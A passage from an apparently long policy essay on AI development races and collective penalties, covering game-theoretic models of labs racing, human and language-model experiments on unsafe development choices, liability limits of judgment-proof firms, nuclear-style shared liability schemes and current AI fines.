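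The share of the danger attributed to the prize depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If labs first count all the hazard they add, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The order matters because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger is more willing to take risks for the prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent.

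That average falls to 44 per cent if the race carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent. At the lower risk, ignored harm explains more of the difference than the prize does, which makes the race more like the situation on the lake.

Gan describes these inputs as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the size of the prize or how much it depends on speed. Gan assumed that racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, then set the prize's sensitivity to speed at the level that produces this behaviour. The prize therefore matters so much partly because of this assumption, since nothing else in the model could make the labs race so fast. With half that sensitivity, they would use 8 per cent of their computing power for capability research, and the probability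 of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. The model also leaves out revenue during the takeoff period and all losses to people outside the labs.

In this model, restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the same cut would achieve if it applied to all three labs. The rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab earns anyway. With a smaller prize, they might speed up if one lab showed a little restraint.

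### Whether more rivals make the race worse

Each additional firm on the lake makes the trap worse, and Gan finds the same for labs. Two racing labs carry a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe, three carry 75 per cent, and four or five carry 81 per cent. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't in itself make the industry more dangerous. In the cases Gan calculated, the total risk also rises if each new lab brings its own hazard.

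Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the risk rises.

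Polborn's earlier model gives the opposite result. Each player decides how few restrictions to place on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger but a catastrophe more likely, and the risk depends on the player with the fewest restrictions. Suppose winning is worth a tenth of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and being 10 per cent stronger than a rival multiplies the odds of beating it by 1.3. Polborn's formula then gives a 6.7 per cent probability of catastrophe with two players and 4.5 per cent with five. If the same advantage multiplied the odds by 17, the probabilities would be 42 and 32 per cent.

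Additional players reduce the risk here because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a player's loss from a catastrophe doesn't depend on how many others it harms. But these figures are for the safest equilibrium. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a careful player can't reduce the danger from a reckless one. Polborn finds that two players are the worst case only if the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe.

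The effect of adding a lab therefore depends on where the danger comes from. If each lab adds its own risk, a safety budget would have to restrain more risk with five labs than with three. If the danger comes only from the most reckless lab, another lab might do little harm, unless it is the most eager to win. In Polborn's model, the most eager player alone determines which levels of restraint can last, so one newcomer that wanted to win badly enough could undo an agreement among the others.

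Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that the other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part. The firm on the lake that would lose 52 by shutting down keeps operating for the same reason. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this may be why some firms ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each firm.

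They are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm can do. If a firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its rivals slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's main example the rivals also slow down, but not enough to make a common rule unnecessary.

### What a fine on the whole group would add

None of these models includes a fine on all the labs together, but adding one to their payoffs shows roughly how large it would have to be. In Gan's model, suppose that a regulator fines every lab in proportion to the amount by which the industry's total hazard exceeds the level under the common rule. For each percentage point of extra hazard, let the fine equal t per cent of what a lab expects to earn. A lab already loses 1 per cent of its expected earnings through the hazard itself, so the fine multiplies its concern about the danger by 1 + t. The labs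 keep to the common rule when

8.25/(1 + t) = 0.25

which gives t = 32. Without the prize, the 8.25 would be 0.75 and t would be 2, the number of other labs that share the danger. That is the same rule that gave a rate of 4 for the five firms on the lake. So with these inputs, the prize makes the required fine 16 times as large. Such a fine might be more than a lab could pay.

A smaller fine can be enough when the labs watch each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms would normally race at a hazard of 4 per cent. A regulator could discourage this by taking a fixed fraction of both firms' profits for as long as the leader is above the safety threshold. Without the fine, joint racing is worth 11.1 and joint pacing 10, so a fine of 10 per cent of profits makes the two equal. If its rival never responded, a firm that raced alone would get 25, and removing that advantage would take a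 fine of 60 per cent. The fine can be lower when rivals respond because the prospect of retaliation also deters firms, as it did on the lake.

There is one situation in which no group fine would work, whatever its size. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who are close to deploying AGI, when each expects the other to deploy if it doesn't. Suppose that the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, there is an even chance that the AI is safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 200. The player who deploys first expects

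0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60

The player who waits has no chance of the prize but still faces the catastrophe, so it expects −100. Deploying first is better by 40. If the loss from the catastrophe were 400, deploying first would yield −160 and waiting −200, still a difference of 40. A loss that both players bear doesn't influence which of them deploys, which Tan calls the "cancellation effect".

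A group fine would also cancel out, since both players would owe it no matter which of them deployed, much like the fixed penalty on the lake when every firm emits 9. The result depends on assuming that somebody will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide before the race begins. Mutual restraint can then be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is larger than the advantage of moving first. A group fine could help at that earlier stage by making restraint more attractive while each player can still expect the other to cooperate.

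For the later stage, Tan proposes a charge on only the player who deploys an unsafe system. If the charge is twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, a player deploys only when the expected benefit outweighs the expected loss to both players. A regulator could impose this charge only if it could tell which player had deployed which system.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but that its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the size of the market. With few firms, more resources can make development safer because the firms can afford more safety work. Collecting a fine from such firms might therefore increase the danger, a side effect that the lake example doesn't show. The threat of a fine wouldn't have this effect as long as everyone complied.

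Reducing the prize is the alternative to raising the penalty. Tan considers an agreement in which the winner gives part of its gains to the loser. In the example with a prize of 100, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent for the players to wait as long as is best for both. In the lake example, if the winner of a prize of 100 had to divide it equally among all five firms, the fixed penalty needed to deter a lone defector would fall from 108 to 28.

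Labs could also remove the prize for speed by sharing what they learn. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capabilities discovery can't get ahead of one another. Each lab's research then moves all of them forward, so each lab bears the full hazard its work adds, and the labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan cautions that real publications are late and incomplete, which partly restores the race, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

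## Experiments in which people and language models play AI developers

In the models of the race for a prize, each firm works out what its choices are worth and acts on the answer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people actually choose by pairing strangers online and having them play rival companies for money.

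In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Against a safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 points that round and Safe earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, they earned 2 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

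The winner risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. A winner who chose Unsafe half the time under the 60 per cent maximum therefore had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but a player who lost the race faced none.

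The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. The table shows the points a player could expect from making the same choice in every round, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices by participants |
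|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

### A larger risk made little difference

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent cut the expected earnings of a player who always chose Unsafe by three-quarters, yet participants chose Unsafe just as often. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered predictions that they would choose it less often, and that people who took more risk in a separate gambling task would choose differently in the race. The results supported neither prediction.

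The researchers added the treatment with a 10 per cent risk later. Its rate of unsafe choices was about 8 percentage points higher than in the 60 per cent treatment, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69 per cent of the people in the 10 per cent treatment came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment. When the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for the influence of rivals on each other, they could no longer distinguish the effect of the risk level from zero.

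Some of this indifference makes strategic sense. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, a player who expects the rival to choose Unsafe in every round earns slightly more by doing the same (6.8 points instead of 5.4). That player is in much the same position as a firm on the lake that owes a fixed penalty whatever it does. A player who expects the rival to play safe needs only one unsafe choice to win. In a nine-round race with the same 90 per cent maximum, that choice carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback but raises the player's average earnings from 59 points to about 99.

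But participants chose Unsafe far more than once. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything. In the researchers' simulations, where simulated players tend to copy strategies that earn more, unsafe play almost disappeared once the maximum risk rose well above 60 per cent. The simulations matched the participants' behaviour most closely when earnings only weakly influenced which strategies spread.

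Participants responded more to each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. People whose first choice was Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe choices mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns don't establish cause.

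### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

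People also varied far more than any single model. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people's sequences fell into all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two patterns, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A model whose average is close to the human one, such as GPT-5.4-nano, therefore doesn't necessarily play as people do.

Several models reacted to the risk much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 72 per cent of the time when it was 60 per cent, and 54 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing Unsafe at the lowest risk to almost never at the highest. The two OpenAI models showed no consistent response.

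The wording of the instructions could matter more than the rules. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as someone who takes risks rather than avoids them, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but was right only 22 per cent of the time when updating the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs. Qwen was not one of the seven models, so this doesn't show that they were confused, but a sensible-looking move is poor evidence that a model understands the game.

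With more companies in the race, unsafe play showed no steady trend. The researchers tried this with only two models:

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16% | 84% |
| Four | 27% | 87% |
| Five | 22% | 84% |

Adding companies also changes the payoffs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of group size. When everyone plays safe, each company's payoff per round is 1 point in a pair, 0 in a group of four and −0.2 in a group of five. Without a description of its executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last, while GPT-5.4-nano's rate hardly changed with its position in the race.

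### Why a private risk is not a group penalty

The human result casts doubt on schemes that rely on the size of a threatened loss. In the lake example, a larger fixed penalty means a firm needs less trust in its neighbours to comply, but that helps only if firms weigh the penalty against their doubts about those neighbours. If they mostly copy what a rival has just done, as the participants seemed to, a regulator might achieve more by showing each firm that the others are complying than by raising the penalty.

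However, the setback in this race depended on a player's own choices, so anyone could avoid it by playing safe, and it spared whoever came second. A group penalty instead falls on every firm when the total exceeds the ceiling, including careful firms and those that are behind. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a disaster ruins both firms, but in this race one player's recklessness did not put the other's earnings at risk of a setback, so apart from the prize, the players had no reason to keep each other careful.

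Fernández Domingos and Han varied the probability of the loss but not its amount, and a player had only about £2.40 to lose in a race of average length. A company facing a fine of billions might consider the risk more carefully than the players did.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, describe an earlier experiment with a different game, in which groups of people had to collect enough money to protect their savings from a shared disaster. Half the groups succeeded when failure carried a 90 per cent risk of losing everything, and none did when it carried a 10 per cent risk.

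### Language models under a collective threat

Huynh and colleagues gave that game to five language models and ran 3,950 games in all. Each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, all six face the same known risk of losing whatever they have kept. This is close to a fixed group penalty, because a player who has contributed its full share of 20 can still lose the rest if the others contribute too little.

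The equilibria are similar too. Everyone paying 20 is an equilibrium when the risk is at least 50 per cent, but everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium at any risk, since no player can fill the pool alone.

When six copies of the same model played together, the results were:

| Model | Average payment per player when the risk was zero | Groups that reached the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|
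| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% |

The high success rates don't show that the threat worked. Four of the five models paid about the same at every risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk and the money helped nobody. Several correctly identified which choice earned more at a given risk but kept paying the same amount. When the researchers told the models that only a player's own payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna paid 7.7 units at a 10 per cent risk and 20.1 at 90 per cent, a clearer switch than any other model made.

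Qwen's groups failed because its players typically contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last. One such player could make a group of otherwise reliable players fail. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Claude Haiku's groups usually contributed slightly more than they had to, so they could cover the shortfall. Similarly, five firms that aim for exactly 25 units have no margin for error, while firms that aim for 24 can tolerate a small error.

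Some models respond precisely to incentives. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned Holmstrom's problem of teamwork into a game in which an agent can pay for a safety check that protects a colleague. The check always benefits the team, but the agent profits only if its share of the team's reward is large enough. With the partner's behaviour fixed, GPT-5.6 Sol never bought the check when its share was just below the break-even point and always bought it when its share was just above. Claude Fable 5 bought the check in 98 per cent of the decisions where it lost money by doing so, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. A group penalty tested on such a model might appear to work even if the model would have taken care without it.

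Competition can also remove the careful players. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents copied whichever of their five partners earned more. At a 90 per cent risk, 47 per cent of groups would reach the target, compared with 76 per cent if the models were chosen at random. In a larger population of 30 agents, copying favoured the model that paid its exact share. Labs that compare themselves with a few direct rivals are more like the group of six. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar process with strategies written by three models, and selfish strategies took over in the larger groups.

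Letting agents make or enforce rules has had mixed results. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and wrote their own rules. This raised the whole community's survival rate by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to support everyone. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish one another, a practice that sustains cooperation among people. It produced no gain among the agents, who often punished the largest contributors.

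### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines an AI race with a ceiling on total risk and a penalty on everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest experiments on monitoring, liability and a coordinated slowdown, but their game included none of these measures.

Even a well-designed game can't predict how often a lab would break its limit. A participant decides alone, within two minutes, for a couple of pounds, whereas a lab's board can overrule its chief executive, its investors can withdraw their money if it falls behind, and a government can change the rules while labs are competing. Language models' choices also depend heavily on the instructions they receive. Games are more useful for comparing rules. If a penalty fails among players who know the rules and see the results at once, there is reason to doubt it before anyone tries it on companies. Success would be weaker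 evidence that it would work, since companies can also lobby against a penalty or hide what they do.

The experiment could use the five-company version of the race without the private setback. Suppose the group may make five unsafe choices in total. If each player makes one, they tie and each receives 20 points of the 100-point prize. A player who makes one more unsafe choice wins all 100, a gain of about 81 points including the extra points for that round. A fixed group penalty would therefore have to exceed 81 points, and the researchers would have to give participants some money at the start to pay it with.

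Four versions would separate the main explanations:

- a group penalty of 40, which is too small to deter a self-interested player
- a group penalty of 120, which is large enough if the player expects the others to comply
- a group penalty of 120, with a chance for the players to talk first
- a fine of 120 only on players who exceed their own allowance

If the two silent groups behaved alike, the size of the penalty would matter less than the theory assumes. If talking then reduced unsafe choices, mistrust would be a likely reason for the failure, as it seemed to be in the pollution experiments. Comparing the collective penalty with the individual fine would show how much depends on fining everyone for one player's breach. The researchers could also test whether seeing a rival in the lead sets off a race by showing some groups only the total number of unsafe choices and other groups each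 player's position.

With 50 groups in each version, the experiment would need 1,000 people. At the rates Fernández Domingos and Han paid, the participants would earn at most £7,000 in total.

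## How large a penalty AI labs could be made to pay

A penalty deters a breach only if its size times the chance that the regulator imposes it exceeds the gain from the breach. On the lake, where the firm that produces the most wins a prize of 100, a firm gains 108 if it is the only one to break the ceiling. A penalty just above 108 is enough if the regulator punishes every breach. The penalty must exceed 216 if the regulator punishes half of them, and 1,080 if it punishes one in ten. However large a penalty the rule sets, the regulator can't collect more than the firm has.

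### When the fine is larger than the company

Suppose a firm is worth 50, or four years' earnings, if it complies, and a breach would add 108. A fine of 158 then takes everything the firm has, and a larger fine takes no more. If the regulator punishes half of all breaches, a firm that breaks the ceiling ends up with 158 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 79. That is more than the 50 it would have by complying, so no fine can deter it at that rate of punishment. To deter the firm, the regulator would have to punish more than about 68 per cent of breaches. Whenever a breach earns more than the firm is worth, even total confiscation fails to deter it unless the regulator punishes more than half of breaches.

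Certain punishment fails too if the regulator can't seize the gain. If the owners can keep the 108 from the regulator, it can take only the 50, and they still end up 58 ahead. For a lab, much of the gain might be knowledge that staff and investors could take to a new company after a bankruptcy.

Economists call a party "judgment proof" if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats liability of $100,000 exactly like liability of $30,000. Such people take too many risks and too little care. Suppose an accident would cost its victims 100, the company responsible owns 30, and a precaution costing 4 would cut the chance of an accident from 15 to 5 per cent. The precaution would save the victims 10 on average but the company only 3, so the company skips it.

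Shavell shows that the problem is milder when a company is liable only if it was negligent. Taking the precaution frees the company from liability, which saves it 4.5 on average and makes the precaution worth its cost. A fine for exceeding an individual limit has the same advantage, since a lab that stays within the limit pays nothing. A group penalty has less of this advantage, because a careful lab may still have to pay when another lab is careless.

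A proportional group penalty can also fail to deter firms that cannot pay it in full. At the rate of 4, five firms that emit 9 each owe 80 apiece. If each can pay only 50, a firm that cuts back to 5 still owes 64, more than it can pay. Shutting down would leave it owing 44, which saves it only 6. So each firm keeps emitting 9, and the equilibrium in which everybody pollutes returns. The same would happen in Gan's model of three racing labs, where the fine needed to enforce a common rule was 32 per cent of a lab's expected earnings for each percentage point of extra hazard. About 3 points of extra hazard would take all of a lab's expected earnings, and beyond that the fine would give it no reason to slow down.

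The sums that labs can pay or insure are small next to the cost of a catastrophe. OpenAI's insurance is reportedly capped at about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

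Some remedies reach beyond the company's own assets. Shavell discusses making related parties, such as a parent company, liable, which helps if they can control the risky conduct. Criminal penalties can deter people who have little money to lose, though they are costly to society. A government could also require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may exclude parties who ought to be allowed to take part. In AI, it would favour large companies over new labs, even careful ones.

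### Charging before the harm occurs

Damages for a catastrophe come too late to prevent it, and perhaps too late for anyone to collect them. The threat of damages may still deter a lab, but only up to the value of what the lab owns, and only if its managers take the danger seriously. A safety budget therefore needs a ceiling below the level at which disaster becomes likely, and a penalty for exceeding that ceiling. A regulator can measure such a breach while there is still time to act.

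The longer a regulator takes to penalize a lab, the further below the dangerous level the ceiling has to be. METR's staff needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic. If a government took another six weeks to impose a penalty, the whole process would take about four months. On the recent trend, the length of task that models can complete doubles in about that time, so a ceiling based on that measure would have to be at half the dangerous level or lower.

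Charging for risk before an accident happens also makes the penalty easier to pay. One of Shavell's examples is a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, but whose expected damage is only about $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. The owner could pay $100,000 even without enough money to cover an accident. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss has an expected cost of $10 billion a year. A very large company might be able to pay that, but hardly any could pay a trillion dollars.

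Setting the charge is difficult because somebody has to estimate the 1 per cent. If the estimate could be three times too high or too low, the right charge could be anything from about $3 billion to $30 billion. A lab would also be paying for harm that might never happen, so it would have good reason to fight the estimate in court.

### Penalties that take away the prize

A regulator can also punish labs by taking away something other than money. The table compares four penalties that a government could impose on every lab if the labs breach a shared ceiling.

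| Penalty | Does it grow with the prize? | Does it harm labs that complied? | Would a government carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Not if the sum is fixed | Yes | Likely if small, doubtful if it would bankrupt the industry |
| Withdrawal of computing power | Yes, if it stops labs from competing for the prize | Yes, though a government could target the offender | Possible, but customers would lose services too |
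| Compulsory pause | Only partly, because the leader keeps its lead | Yes | Doubtful if foreign rivals keep going |
| Loss of permission to release models | Yes, if labs can earn the prize only by releasing | Yes, though a government could target the offender | More likely, especially against one model |

A fine set as a share of revenue, instead of a fixed sum, would grow with the company. But revenue reflects what a lab sells today, and the lab may be competing for a market that doesn't exist yet. A fine also doesn't directly reduce the danger, because a lab that pays it still has the model.

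Computing power is harder to replace than money in the short run, and a lab can't train new models without it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that national rules based on computing power could include approval in advance, reports on how data centres are used, and controls on release. Belfield presents these as ways to govern development, not as punishments, but a government with such controls would know where the chips were and could order their owners to stop supplying a lab. If it cut only the computing power used for training, existing customers would keep their services, but models trained before the cut would also remain.

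A pause directly stops the total from rising, but it may barely punish the lab that caused it. Suppose a breach raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 20 to 60 per cent, and the pause then leaves each lab's chances unchanged. At 10 per cent interest, a one-year delay lowers the value of the prize by only about 9 per cent. The pause would have to last eleven and a half years to cancel the lab's gain from the breach. A shorter pause would be enough if the other labs could use it to catch up, for example if the government let them continue until they reached the leader's level.

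Governments sometimes close a whole industry when its members together exceed a limit, as happened to the Hawaiian swordfish fleet in 2006 and 2019. Closing AI labs would probably be harder, because they are at the centre of a national investment boom and officials may fear giving another country a decisive advantage.

Withholding permission to release a model comes closest to making the penalty large enough, because a lab that breaks the limit loses the prize it was competing for. Suppose a customer on the lake awards a contract worth 100 every year to the firm that produces the most, and firms that tie draw lots. The regulator cancels the award in any year when the total passes 25. A firm that defects alone then earns 20.5 and no prize. If every firm complies, each can expect 12.5 plus a fifth of 100, or 32.5. Any prize above 40 is enough to deter a lone defector without a fine, and a larger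 prize is a stronger deterrent.

The earlier problem remains, because once the other four firms have passed the ceiling, the fifth can't save the prize by holding back. A ban on release also leaves a lab free to use its model internally, so it would work best with limits on internal use, which are much harder to check.

Some governments have already acted against individual labs. CSIS notes that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In September 2026 California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation that includes the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). These cases make it believable that a government would penalize a single offender, but they are weak evidence that it would punish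 every lab for what one had done.

The companies want such powers limited to severe threats. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a confidential draft from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The test applies to one model at a time, so ten models that each threatened $900 million in damage would all be allowed.

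### How reactor owners pay for one another's accidents

The nearest existing scheme to a group penalty on a dangerous industry is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the owners of nuclear reactors share the cost of a major accident at any one of them. The act also limits how much they owe, since its purpose was partly to encourage private investment in nuclear power. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the federal nuclear regulator in July 2025, describes the layers:

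- Each reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance.
- If an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor owner pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this comes to about $15 billion.
- If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, owners can owe up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
- Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide further relief.

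The total is more than $16 billion, but reactor owners wouldn't have to pay their shares all at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a yearly limit of $24.7 million per reactor, so a full payment would take more than six years. Congress has extended the act to the end of 2065.

The shared layer has never paid out, because no accident since the act began has exceeded the first layer. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal fees. So there is no direct evidence on how owners behave when they have to pay for somebody else's accident.

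The shared payment is by design a weak deterrent. Suppose an accident does $15.5 billion of damage. The company whose reactor failed owes about $158 million for that reactor, which is 1 per cent of the damage and the same amount per reactor as every careful owner pays. Splitting one bill among five firms on the lake cut each firm's incentive to a fifth, and here the bill is split among 95 reactors. The company may also lose its plant, which is probably a much stronger reason to be careful.

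The nuclear industry does have a reason to watch its members. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join INPO. In one case, a utility did not heed INPO's warnings, so INPO took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

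Besides shared bills, Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, attributes that power to peer pressure, public trust that one accident could destroy for everyone, and a constant threat of government action. Trout also recounts that the insurers estimated the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report at the time estimated one in 20,000. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, but regulators, insurers and INPO were all at work, so their effects are hard to separate.

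### Proposals to copy the scheme for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal follows the nuclear model closely. AI developers alone would be liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, whether or not they had been careless. Each developer would have to carry insurance up to the cap, which should be well above what it could pay itself. Trout suggests that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would make labs do less without making them more careful. Insurance would turn a remote and uncertain loss into a yearly bill, so it would also affect the managers who most underestimate the danger.

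That works only if insurers can tell a careful lab from a careless one. Shavell proved that when insurers can't observe care, compulsory full insurance gives companies no reason to be careful, since they pay the same premium however careful they are and lose nothing in an accident.

Friedman would make the labs the last layer. If one lab caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest in proportion to their own riskiness, which a formula would estimate from figures such as computing power and revenue. Suppose each of the five firms on the lake is worth 50, and one causes damage of 200. The offender pays 50 and goes bankrupt, and the other four, if equally risky, pay 37.5 each. The victims receive 200 instead of 50. The offender loses no more than it would without the scheme, so it has no added reason to be careful, but each of the other firms now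 stands to lose 37.5 if the offender causes such damage.

Friedman expects labs in this position to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on audits. To the objection that a lab might take more risks if others pay for part of the damage, he replies that the offender must first spend everything it has, and that any remaining temptation makes its rivals watch it more closely. He concedes that bankrupting a lab could be a mistake if it were close to a safety breakthrough, or if a less scrupulous company would buy what was left. But exceptions for such labs would weaken the threat, and every lab would try to qualify for one.

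A mutual insurer, owned by the labs it covers, could do the monitoring. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Trout has a commercial interest in the subject, having joined a start-up that insures AI risks. In his January article he notes that US law already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, but that a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude an AI company. A reckless lab could also stay out if insurance were voluntary.

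The first objection to copying the nuclear scheme is that there are too few labs. To raise $15 billion, five labs would owe $3 billion each, which may be possible. To cover a loss on the scale of the pandemic, they would owe $3.2 trillion each. CSIS adds that a failure in one widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once, whereas insurance works best when losses are independent. It recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop, based on Price-Anderson and phased in. Taxpayers would then bear part of the risk that the labs create.

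Definitions would also cause trouble. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity needs. A release of radiation is comparatively easy to identify, but experts might argue for years about whether an AI model contributed to a terrorist attack.

Insurers may not be good at pricing the danger either. Trout cites Schwarcz and Wolff, who think liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that encourage AI companies to reduce safety risks. Trout replies that insurers can test AI models far more cheaply than reactors, and that even crude premiums based on a lab's size would discourage excessive activity. The second argument is more relevant to a safety budget, because a premium that rises with activity slows every lab, even if nobody can measure how careful each one is. For now, though, insurers are moving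 away from covering AI, with more than 60 filing in 2026 to exclude it from their policies, according to CSIS.

AI labs compete more directly than reactor owners did, and that difference may matter more than any of this. Reactor owners could show one another how they ran their plants with little risk to their business, since most sold electricity in their own territories. A lab that let rivals inspect it would risk giving away its lead. All these schemes also still begin with an accident. They could supply the money and the inspectors for a safety budget, but they could not set its limit.

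### What current law can charge

The largest fines in current AI law come from Europe, where they grow with a company's sales:

| Law | Largest fine for developers of the most capable models |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

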